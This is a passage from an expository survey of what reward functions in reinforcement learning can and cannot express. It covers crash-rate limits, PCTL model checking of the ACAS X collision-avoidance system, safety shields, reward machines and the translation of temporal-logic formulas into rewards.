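A limit on an average also does not control how much results vary between runs. An average of six deliveries could mean six in every run, or twelve in half the runs and none in the others. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that an objective built from expected rewards cannot capture properties of a distribution that depend on more than its mean.

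Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns 5.5 on average, but one might reasonably prefer the sure 5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit adds less utility. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. A designer might therefore look for a second reward function whose return is the square root of the original return on every trajectory.

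Theorem 2 rules this out when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. In that case, if two reward functions rank all trajectories the same way, one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus a constant. This affine change doesn't alter any choice between gambles, so it can't make the agent more cautious.

To see why, suppose three actions earn low, middle and high rewards. If γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of low and high actions has the same return as always taking the middle one. The second reward function has to preserve this tie, which fixes where its middle reward lies between the other two. Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some lower bound must be. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, because the first difference between two trajectories outweighs all later ones.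 But no affine transformation turns one set of rewards into the other. The condition matters little in practice because γ is usually 0.9 or more.

The theorem considers every conceivable trajectory, including those that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate note an exception for designers who consider only the possible trajectories. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies everything that came before. The designer can then transform the return in any way, though the resulting rewards won't carry over to other environments.

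*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives another example in which the agent needs memory. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second number, also 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, but choosing the opposite of the first number guarantees a total of 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the second policy is better, but the agent must remember the first number to follow it. Including that number in the state removes the need for memory.

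### Seventeen formalisms compared

Memory doesn't solve the problem of the crash limit. Subramani and colleagues proved, for all 289 ordered pairs of their seventeen formalisms, whether one can express every policy ordering that the other can. One objective they used was to make a certain trajectory occur with at least some probability, such as 0.5, while being indifferent to anything higher. Even a formalism that gives an arbitrary score to each complete trajectory cannot express this, because it averages the scores. If the trajectory scores higher than the alternatives, making it more likely always raises the average.

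A function applied after taking the average can express the company's ordering. For example, it can give a policy a score equal to its deliveries if its crash rate is at most 1%, and minus its crash rate in percentage points otherwise. B then scores 6, A scores 5 and C scores −1.5. A function applied to each return before averaging can express caution about risk, but a limit on an average requires a function applied afterwards.

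Formalisms that allow any function of several expected rewards are very expressive, but matching every ordering they can express can take one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state. On the grid from the opening example, that is 11 × 4 × 11, or 484 reward functions. Even these formalisms can't express some lexicographic orderings. Each crash rate would need its own interval of scores to separate policies with more and fewer deliveries, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals.

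Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressivity but only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable, and they did not study the trade-off between expressivity and tractability. Their conclusion also concerns whole formalisms, not every specification within them. The crash limit belongs to a class that may be intractable in general, but there are well-developed methods for solving it as a constrained MDP.

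If the model is known, a tester can calculate the crash rate from the visit counts. Otherwise she has to run the agent and count crashes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, she needs 299 consecutive runs without a crash, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Policy A would pass that test only about 22% of the time, so a longer test that allows a few crashes would be better. Policy B is exactly at the limit, and no number of runs can reliably distinguish it from a policy slightly over. A company that needs evidence of compliance would therefore have to train its agent to a stricter limit than 1%.

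## Aircraft that must not collide: probabilistic temporal logic

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The established system, TCAS, uses deterministic rules. Its limits became clear in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a pilot responded in a way the rules did not cover. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore decided to create a successor, ACAS X, which uses probabilities to model what pilots and aircraft might do. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

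*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) used probabilistic temporal logic to check an earlier, published version of ACAS X while the system was still in development.

### A table of advice computed from costs

The model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft pass through the same point on the map. Its state records the difference in height, both climb rates, the latest advice and whether the pilot is following it. Each second, ACAS X either reports "clear of conflict" or gives an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". A pilot who gets a first instruction has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow it, so about 16% of pilots haven't reacted after ten seconds. A near mid-air collision occurs in the model if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they pass.

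The designers set a cost for a near collision, for starting an alert, for strengthening one and for switching between "climb" and "descend", and a small reward for ending an alert. A program then works backwards from the moment of passing. Let Tₜ(s, a) be the expected total cost of giving advice a in state s with t seconds left. Then

Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next piece of advice a′. The aircraft carries T as a look-up table, and ACAS X gives whichever advice has the lowest cost.

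ACAS X therefore comes from an ordinary reward function, with penalties as negative rewards. The requirement that aircraft must not collide enters only as a penalty, which the optimisation trades off against the penalty for alerts. We cannot tell from these penalties how much risk remains, or whether the table has faults that nobody thought to penalise.

### The grammar of PCTL

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic in 1994, in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*. It replaces CTL's "on every path" and "on some path" with limits on probability. In the version that Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, use, there are formulas about states, φ, and formulas about runs, Φ:

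- φ is a simple statement, "not φ", "φ₁ and φ₂", or P⋈r(Φ);
- Φ is X φ, φ₁ U φ₂, or φ₁ U≤k φ₂.

X means "next" and U means "until". The formula φ₁ U≤k φ₂ means that φ₂ holds within k steps and φ₁ holds at every step until φ₂ does. The symbol ⋈ stands for a comparison such as ≥ or <, and r is a number from 0 to 1. A state satisfies P⋈r(Φ) if p ⋈ r, where p is the probability that a run from that state satisfies Φ. As before, F means "eventually" and G means "always". F≤k means "within k steps".

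These definitions assume a Markov chain, a model with fixed probabilities for the next state and no choice of action. Fixing a policy in an MDP produces a Markov chain.

"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than CTL's "on every path". If someone tosses a coin forever, heads eventually comes up with probability 1, although one path consists entirely of tails.

### Checking a formula step by step

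A model checker starts with the smallest parts of a formula and works outwards, finding the set of states that satisfy each part.

1. For a simple statement, it looks up the states where the statement is true. For "not" and "and", it takes the complement of a set or the intersection of two.
2. For P⋈r(Φ), it calculates the probability of Φ from every state, then keeps the states whose probability meets the limit.
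3. It treats the resulting set as a new simple statement and moves on to the next larger part.

The calculation in the second step depends on the operator. For X φ, the program adds up the probabilities of moving straight into a φ-state. For an "until" with a deadline of k, it repeats a similar sum k times. Without a deadline, it first searches the graph for states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, then solves a system of linear equations for the others.

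Suppose a system has two working states, s0 and s1. From s0, it moves to s1 with probability 0.8, stays in s0 with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.1. From s1, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9, returns to s0 with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.05. The run ends when the system fails or reaches the goal. The requirement is to reach the goal within three steps with probability at least 0.8, written P≥0.8(F≤3 goal).

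With one step left, the probability of success is 0 from s0 and 0.9 from s1. With two steps left, it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from s0 and still 0.9 from s1. With three, it is 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.792 from s0, so the requirement fails.

If there is no deadline, the two probabilities x₀ and x₁ satisfy

x₀ = 0.1x₀ + 0.8x₁ and x₁ = 0.9 + 0.05x₀

which gives x₀ = 0.72/0.86, or about 0.837. P≥0.8(F goal) therefore holds. A deadline of four steps would also have been enough, because the probability is then 0.828.

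The computation grows linearly with the length of the formula and only polynomially with the number of states. Unlike the delivery company's crash tests, it involves no sampling, so it can distinguish a policy exactly at the limit from one slightly over it, if the model is right.

### Letting the agent choose

In an MDP, the probability depends on the policy, so the model checker calculates the lowest and highest probabilities any policy can produce. It uses the same sums but takes the minimum or maximum over the available actions at each state. By the usual convention, P≥0.8(Φ) holds if even the worst policy satisfies Φ with probability at least 0.8.

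Suppose the system can also move carefully in s0. It then reaches s1 with probability 0.5, stays with 0.48 and fails with only 0.02.

| Deadline | Worst policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.666 | 0.796 |
| Four steps | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| None | 0.837 | 0.909 |

No policy reaches a probability of 0.8 within three steps, some do within four, and all do without a deadline. The best three-step policy moves carefully at first, then switches to the fast action if it is still in s0, because too few steps remain to keep moving carefully. With no deadline, always moving carefully is best.

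A reward function can express a single reachability probability exactly. If the designer gives an undiscounted reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected return is its probability of reaching the goal. If the policy must reach the goal by a deadline, the state must also include a clock. With a discount factor of 0.8, however, always moving fast has an expected return of 0.644 and always moving carefully has only 0.600, although the careful policy is more likely to reach the goal.

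Limits on that probability, alone or joined with "and", raise the same difficulties as the delivery company's limits on crashes and deliveries.

### One limit inside another

PCTL also allows a probability limit inside another formula. Suppose an agent reaches a certain junction in 1% of its runs. There it can take a harmless action or one that causes a crash with probability 0.2. Even if it always takes the risky action, it crashes in only 0.2% of runs, well within an overall limit of 1%. A nested formula can require that whenever the agent is at the junction, its probability of crashing from there is at most 10%:

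P≥1(G(not junction, or P≤0.1(F crash)))

An agent that always takes the harmless action meets this requirement, and so does one that tosses a coin between the two actions, but an agent that always takes the risky action does not. Under any reward function, the coin-tossing agent's value is the average of the other two agents' values. A reward function that values the coin-tossing and harmless agents equally must therefore give the risky agent the same value too.

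Some nested formulas avoid this problem. The manager of the building with locking doors might require the robot always to stay where it could get back to the start within ten steps with probability at least 0.99. In PCTL this is P≥1(G P≥0.99(F≤10 start)), but the inner limit must refer to the best policy available from each state, since a robot that is busy working has no plan to return. A program can calculate those best probabilities and list the states that meet the limit. It then repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead off the list, and the robot can stay within the states that remain. As with the simpler requirement to keep a way back, an ordinary reward function can then penalise leaving the list.

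A reward function generally cannot reproduce the requirement if the inner probability depends on the policy being judged, as it does at the junction. If that probability depends only on the environment, a reward function can reproduce the requirement for one environment at a time.

### What the analysis of ACAS X found

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first computed the probability of a near collision, which was at most 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ from any starting state. When they considered only runs in which the pilot always reacts immediately, the maximum fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the near collisions in the model therefore come from pilots who react late or not at all. The second query uses a conditional probability, which basic PCTL lacks.

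They also generated likely examples of near collisions in which the pilot responds promptly. In one, the pilot's aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the other and is climbing fast enough to pass well above it, so ACAS X gives no alert. The other aircraft then begins to climb, and ACAS X tells the pilot to descend just as the other aircraft's climb starts to slow. The two end up 100 feet apart. von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that such a near collision requires the other aircraft to make a fairly complicated manoeuvre at just the wrong time.

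Their second query was nested. A plot of the advice table had shown a region where the aircraft were close together and about to pass, yet ACAS X reported "clear of conflict". They asked for

P=?(F(P=1(X clear) and P>0.1(F near collision)))

where P=? requests the probability itself. The inner part finds every state in which the next advice will be "clear" although the probability of a near collision exceeds 10%. The outer part gives the probability of ever reaching one. With both aircraft flying level, less than 100 feet apart in height and under about 12 seconds from passing, that probability was 1. But from the starting states, 40 seconds out, it was never more than 0.3%. The fault was real but rarely reached.

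The third query looked for split advice, in which ACAS X ends an alert and then starts another. Again, many cases came from pilots who ignored the advice, but some remained when pilots reacted immediately. In one, ACAS X told the pilot to climb, withdrew the instruction after two seconds, and a second later told the pilot to descend. The query was useful mainly for revealing this undesirable pattern, which the costs had not accounted for. The costs may encourage it, because ending one alert and starting another costs less than a direct reversal. A designer could add a penalty for split advice if the state also recorded whether an earlier alert had ended.

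The most awkward finding was that the costs produced an acceptable balance between near collisions and alerts only at the original table's resolution. That table used 21 values each for height and the two climb rates. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed it on a finer grid with the same costs, near collisions became more likely and alerts less frequent. The new tables still had better total scores, because the optimiser had used the extra precision to reduce alerts, which outweighed the added collision risk in the total.

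They recommend instead setting a target for each criterion and searching for costs that meet those targets. Their method repeatedly chooses new costs, computes the best table, and narrows the range of possible results, until it finds a suitable table or proves that none exists. On a finer grid, it found tables that met the original's performance on the other criteria and had about 17% fewer near collisions. When they checked one of these tables at a higher resolution, it gave slightly more alerts than the original, so they advise comparing the final candidates in simulation.

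### The cost of an exact answer

Each variable in a model multiplies the number of states. The original ACAS X grid has 4.8 million states, and a grid with 101 values for each of the three quantities has 536 million. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, could load a simplified version of the smaller model, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after ten minutes. They wrote their own program, which keeps only one second of the encounter in memory at a time and calculates transition probabilities as needed. With parallel processing, their full set of searches took about two days instead of more than a month.

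Statistical model checking avoids the grid by simulating runs and estimating the probability from the results. For the original table, the probability of a near collision, averaged over a range of encounters, was between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000 (with 95% probability). This estimate took 38.8 million simulated encounters. The finest grid used for comparison had given 2.9 in 10,000 and a coarser one 4.9, so the "exact" method was exact only for the gridded model. But sampling needs far more runs for very rare events. Estimating a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ with the same relative precision would take about 11,000 times as many, or more than 400 billion.

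Neither method corrects wrong probabilities. In the two-state example, if the move from s0 to s1 succeeds with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8, and failure has probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, the probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.837 to 0.783 and the requirement is no longer met. For ACAS X, the assumption about how fast pilots react matters far more, as the first query showed, but the study did not vary it.

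*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) later extended the analysis by computing the probabilities of specified events, and the most likely sequences leading to them, for every state of a Markov chain. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead determine the relative positions in which the advice is safe under precisely stated assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that analyses of TCAS and ACAS X had severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits how far their guarantees apply to real encounters.

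### Questions that no program can always answer

Model checking starts with a model and a formula. Finding a policy that makes a PCTL formula true is much harder, and so is finding out whether any model could make it true.

The first problem, synthesis, is difficult partly because one policy has to satisfy every part of the formula. Suppose a formula requires a positive probability of reaching room A and a positive probability of reaching room B, and the agent can choose between them only once. A deterministic policy can reach either room but not both, so the agent has to randomise. Other formulas require it to remember what has happened.

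If the policy must be deterministic and memoryless, synthesis is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed policy quickly, but there may be exponentially many to try. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* that the problem is "highly undecidable" if the policy may depend on the whole history. No algorithm could solve it in every case, even with access to a device that could tell whether any given program halts. Their proof uses only four operators, one of which requires a probability of exactly 5/8, though any value strictly between 0 and 1 would work. The formulas in the proof are ordinary PCTL, so the result applies to PCTL itself. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (2022) also counts the question as settled, although *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) treats it as open.

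Designers can avoid this result by using a more limited language. *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, by Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, gives a synthesis algorithm for formulas in which every probability limit is 0 or 1, as in "possibly" or "almost certainly". It runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Song, Feng and Zhang show that synthesis is also decidable for co-safe properties, which include reaching a goal.

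The second problem, satisfiability, matters to a designer who wants to check whether her requirements contradict one another before she has a model. It remained open for over 30 years, until *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a formula has a finite model. Chodil and Kučera then proved that the general problem is highly undecidable, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always". Therefore, no set of proof rules can derive exactly those PCTL formulas that are always true.

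Their proof takes any simple computer with two counters and builds a PCTL formula that has a model exactly when the computer can return to certain instructions infinitely often. A pair of probabilities represents the number in each counter, and the formula forces these pairs to change as the computer runs. One state can often be split into several whose probabilities average to the same values, which would corrupt the numbers without making the formula false. Chodil and Kučera prevent this by choosing pairs that are corners of a convex shape, because a corner is never the average of other points in the shape.

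These results matter little when checking a finished ACAS X table, because the model and the policy are fixed. But they mean that a general tool for writing PCTL specifications can't be guaranteed to detect every contradiction.

### Shields

A designer can put a shield between the agent and its environment instead of checking a policy in advance. A shield is a program that uses a model to block unsafe actions and substitute safe ones, whatever policy the agent follows. If the agent must never reach a bad state, and this is achievable, the shield can allow every action that is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can still avoid bad ones, and block all others. It then blocks all unsafe policies and never interferes with a safe one.

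*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that when the requirement allows some probability of failure, no shield can stop every policy that violates it without interfering with some that meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that causes certain failure, and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. In one room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the other. If it blocks the bad action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy that takes it only there. If it allows the bad action in both, it lets through the policy that always fails.

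A common method, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable probability of failure by too much. Several small increases can still add up to more than the overall limit on that probability. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add exceptions one at a time, each for a particular history and choice. After each addition, they calculate the highest probability of failure the shield would permit and discard the exception if this exceeds the limit. The order of additions affects which exceptions are kept, because allowing the bad action in one room uses up the risk available for the other.

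They tested this in four small environments. In one, a delivery drone must avoid colliding with others. An unshielded agent trained without regard to safety fails in 24% of runs there.

| Shield | Failure rate, 5% limit | Actions allowed | Failure rate, 20% limit | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield, additive version | 0.1% | 21% | 24% | 100% |
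| Exceptions added between runs | 4.9% | 25% | 16% | 54% |
| Exceptions added in advance | 5.0% | 26% | 20% | 66% |

With the looser limit, the δ-shield allowed every action and broke the limit. The new shields stayed within it and allowed far more than the most cautious shield. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For a drone that chose its actions at random, the new shields allowed almost exactly what the most cautious shield did, perhaps because such a drone seldom repeats a history. The version that learns between runs also has to block a risky choice the first time it appears. If it added exceptions during a run, it could allow the bad action in whichever room the agent entered, and so permit failure in both rooms.

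All these shields need a complete and accurate MDP. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs only the parts relevant to safety, and guarantees that the agent stays within its limit throughout training and can still learn the best safe policy. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each exact probability with a set of possible ones estimated from samples. They prove that their shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set. A single known MDP is a special case of such a set, so they must mean something different by a shield than Heck and colleagues do. The two-room argument would not apply, for example, if the agent had to commit beforehand to how it will divide the permitted risk between the rooms.

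*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works without a complete model. It uses short-term safety signals to learn to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In navigation tests, training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step at a time, and task performance was as good. But this long-term estimate is learned, so it lacks the guarantee that a model checker provides.

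## An agent that must reach a goal: turning temporal formulas into rewards

A learning agent starts without the transition probabilities that a model checker needs, and can only try actions and observe what happens. To make such an agent satisfy a temporal formula, designers usually turn the formula into rewards and run an ordinary learning algorithm. This works only if the policy that earns the most reward is also most likely to satisfy the formula.

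Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal. The safe route always reaches it on the tenth step. The risky route reaches it on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. "Eventually goal" holds with probability 1 on the safe route and 0.9 on the risky one, so the safe route is better. But if the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, discounted by a factor γ per step, the safe route has value γ⁹ and the risky route 0.9. If γ = 0.95, the safe route's value is only 0.63, and the agent learns to take the risky route. The safe route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.988.

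That threshold rises with the risky route's probability of success. γ would have to exceed 0.9989 if the probability were 0.99, and 0.99988 if it were 0.999. A designer who doesn't know the probability can't tell whether her discount factor is high enough, and no value below 1 is high enough for every case.

### Why a cleverer discounted reward does not help

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward for "eventually goal" has the right optimal policies under all transition probabilities. The proof uses an environment much like this one. An agent can gamble, which takes it straight to the goal with probability p, or wait at a door that opens at each step with probability q.

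If p = 1 and q = 0, gambling always succeeds and waiting never does, so the reward must give gambling a higher discounted total by some margin. If q then rises very slightly above 0 and p falls very slightly below 1, the door will eventually open, so waiting reaches the goal with probability 1 and is now the better choice. But the discounted totals hardly change, because the door almost certainly stays shut during the early steps that make up most of the total, so the agent still earns more by gambling. Giving the reward a memory doesn't help, because the proof already allows it to depend on the whole history. A similar proof covers safety formulas such as "always not fire".

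The long-run average reward per step avoids this problem. If the agent receives 1 for every step after reaching the goal, the safe route averages 1 and the risky route 0.9, because the first ten steps don't affect the long-run average. Alur and colleagues show that for reachability and safety formulas, rewards can be chosen so that every policy's average equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

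### Giving the reward a memory

Most methods for learning from a formula first translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and either accepts or rejects it. They then combine the automaton with the MDP, reward transitions that count towards acceptance, and run a standard learning algorithm on the result.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL this is "not petrol until (petrol and next always not petrol)". The automaton has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and it accepts a run that reaches the one-visit state and stays there forever. In the combined model, or product, each state is a pair such as (home, one visit). Whenever the car moves, the program can update both parts without knowing any probabilities.

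The product is necessary because no memoryless reward works here, even if the designer knows every probability. The car can idle at home or drive to the station and back. A car that makes one trip and then idles gets the same average reward as a car that never leaves, because both end up idling at home forever. Discounting doesn't help either, because if driving once and then idling were optimal, both actions would be optimal at home, and a car that always idled would do just as well.

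*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to give a reward this kind of memory. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them as events occur, and a rule giving the reward in each state. One example rewards a robot for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, then gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the run ends without a reward. Entering the office can therefore give a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so the robot's position alone isn't enough to make the reward Markovian. Combining the position with the machine's state makes it Markovian, so ordinary algorithms still apply.

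The agent can also use the machine to learn faster. Since it knows the machine's rules, it can work out from one real move what reward it would have received in each of the machine's states, and learn from all of these cases. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, methods that used the machine's structure needed less experience.

A reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can distinguish, so it can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a room. This doesn't prevent its use with LTL, because every LTL formula has a finite automaton. Classical reward machines return a fixed number for each transition, so they can't represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, though rewards compiled from a formula contain no noise.

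### Formulas that require something forever

Rewarding a robot for visiting the charger doesn't capture "always eventually at the charger", even if the robot has memory and maximizes its average reward. Suppose it earns 1 for each step at the charger and can choose between two jobs. The first takes it past the charger every 100 steps forever. The second keeps it at the charger permanently with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands it elsewhere. The robot would choose the second job, because its expected average reward is 0.9 compared with 0.01 for the first, even though only the first satisfies the formula with probability 1.

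A machine that gave a reward of 1 for each of the 100 steps after a visit would fix this case but fail if visits were 200 steps apart. Alur and colleagues prove that any finite machine whose only input is whether the robot is at the charger fails in some environment. They also review methods that add an adjustable parameter. In one, each visit to an accepting state has a small chance of ending the run in success, and the agent maximises its chance of ending that way. If the chance per visit is small enough, a few early visits add almost nothing to the chance of success, and the best policy is correct. But how small it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as the 0.988 threshold did.

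Alur and colleagues left open whether any reward machine with average rewards could work if the designer built it for a particular set of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that one can. The construction uses loops, which are sets of states and actions within which the robot is certain to stay and can travel from any state to any other. If a loop contains the charger and the robot keeps using all the loop's actions, it will visit the charger infinitely often with probability 1. The machine prescribes one action in each state of such a loop and gives a reward of 1 for every step, near the charger or not, as long as the robot follows the prescription. A robot that deviates gets no reward from then on. The average reward is therefore the same whether the visits are 100 or 200 steps apart. Without the prescription, the robot could collect the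 full reward by idling in a part of the loop away from the charger.

The designer can build this machine if she knows which transitions are possible, even if she doesn't know how likely they are. The machine is then about the same size as the automaton. If she doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records each one when the robot first makes it, recalculates the loops, and lets new discoveries cancel an earlier deviation. This version works for all transition probabilities, but its size grows exponentially.

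A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best. But the translation doesn't preserve the ordering of other policies. A robot that visits the charger forever by a route the machine doesn't specify can get an average reward of 0, the same as a robot that never visits it. This is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' finding that reward machines, LTL and average rewards can each express a task that the others cannot.

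### How much experience is enough

Even with the right reward, a learner still has to find the best policy. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and can calculate in advance how many samples are enough for the algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This number may depend on the size of the environment but not on its transition probabilities.

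Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Eventually goal" fails this test, since a run that hasn't reached the goal yet might still reach it later.

Their illustration has an agent with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. It doesn't know which action is which. Until it sees a transition to the goal or the trap, it can only guess, and the probability of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. From this they derive the lower bound

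N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is certain to be enough.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. This shows that the difficulty appears at ordinary probabilities, though it doesn't prove the theorem, which also covers algorithms nobody has written yet.

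Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas. Suppose one machine never fails and another has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. Over an infinite run, the first is safe with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. Swapping them changes each transition probability by only a millionth but reverses which machine is the better choice. Discounted rewards are robust to such small errors. This difference also rules out a large class of translations from safety formulas to discounted rewards in which a nearly optimal policy for the reward is always nearly optimal for the formula.

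A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent must reach the goal within ten steps and p is one in a million, its chance of success is at most about 0.00001, so a wrong guess can lower that chance only by about that much. As before, a reward function can express the deadline exactly if the state includes a clock. In the two-route example, the safe route still ranks first under a ten-step deadline, with a success probability of 1 against 0.9 for the other route. A nine-step deadline would reverse the ranking, so the designer has to choose the number carefully, but a deadline is much easier to discuss with a client than a discount factor.

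Yang and colleagues list other ways around the problem. A guarantee is possible if the designer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, such as 0.01. An algorithm can also return whatever error bound it has established, although that bound may be 1, which is uninformative. Or the designer can weaken the meaning of the temporal operators, as the methods with an adjustable parameter do.

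*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* instead drops the deadline for learning. Its algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round k, a shrinking tolerance, and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. The paper was the first to show that a learner can reach optimal policies for all LTL formulas in the limit.

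In the two-route example, the discount factor passes the threshold in round 86. If the risky route succeeded with probability 0.999, passing it would take about 9,000 rounds. A user who doesn't know the probability never learns that this has happened, so the result gives her no reason to trust her current policy at any given time.

### Stating preferences as formulas

A user may want to change what a trained agent does without writing a reward function or even knowing the original one. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets users state their preferences in LTL on finite trajectories. For example, a user can ask what an agent walking to a goal past some cliffs would do if it also had to satisfy "eventually treasure" or "always safe", where a cell is safe if it isn't next to a cliff.

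A program turns each formula into a reward machine. A formula that a run can permanently satisfy, such as "eventually treasure", gives a reward of 1 when that happens. A formula that a run can permanently violate, such as "always safe", gives −1 at the first violation. A further reward gives the agent 1 for each action that matches its original policy and −5 for each that doesn't. The user doesn't have to weigh these objectives against each other, because the learning algorithm looks for the policies that no other policy matches or beats on every objective. The user can then compare the results.

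On one map, the algorithm returned four policies: the original, one for each preference, and one that satisfied both. On another, the treasure lay next to a cliff, so no policy could satisfy both preferences, and the algorithm returned three. In a small restaurant, the user asked that the two tables never be dirty at the same time, and the resulting policy finished two steps sooner than the original. This is weak evidence about the method's efficiency, because the original policy was designed to be wasteful.

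The earlier impossibility results don't come up in any of these tests. The environments are deterministic, so discounting can't lead the agent to trade certainty for speed, and every episode ends within 30 steps. The largest environment has 576 states. For the comparison with ordinary Q-learning, however, the researchers sometimes had to add memory to the environment, such as a variable recording that the agent had already found the treasure.

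Lequen and colleagues argue that formulas are easier to read than reward functions and less prone to error. But one formula in their paper seems to be missing a "not". As printed, it requires the agent to be unsafe at every step, while the machine built from it penalises two unsafe steps in a row. They also point out that "always safe" is ambiguous, since some users will mean that a single violation is a failure and others that the agent should be safe as often as possible. Their machine penalises only the first violation, so an agent that has stepped next to a cliff once has no further reason under that formula to keep away. The method accepts only formulas that can be permanently satisfied or permanently violated partway through a run, so "whenever x happens, y eventually follows" needs a deadline for y.

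### Which limits come from rewards

Discounting causes the mistake in the two-route example, since the same reward without a discount ranks the routes correctly. The petrol-station problem comes from a lack of memory and would remain even if the agent knew the whole model. When the agent doesn't know the model, it is impossible to choose a safe discount factor in advance or to give finite-sample guarantees. Such guarantees would still be impossible if the agent used average rewards or learned directly from the formula without a reward.

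If the only aim is to find a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying a formula, these results mean that rewards themselves are no longer an obstacle. That probability is an average over runs, where each run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the delivery company's crash limit, it therefore doesn't conflict with maximising an expected value.

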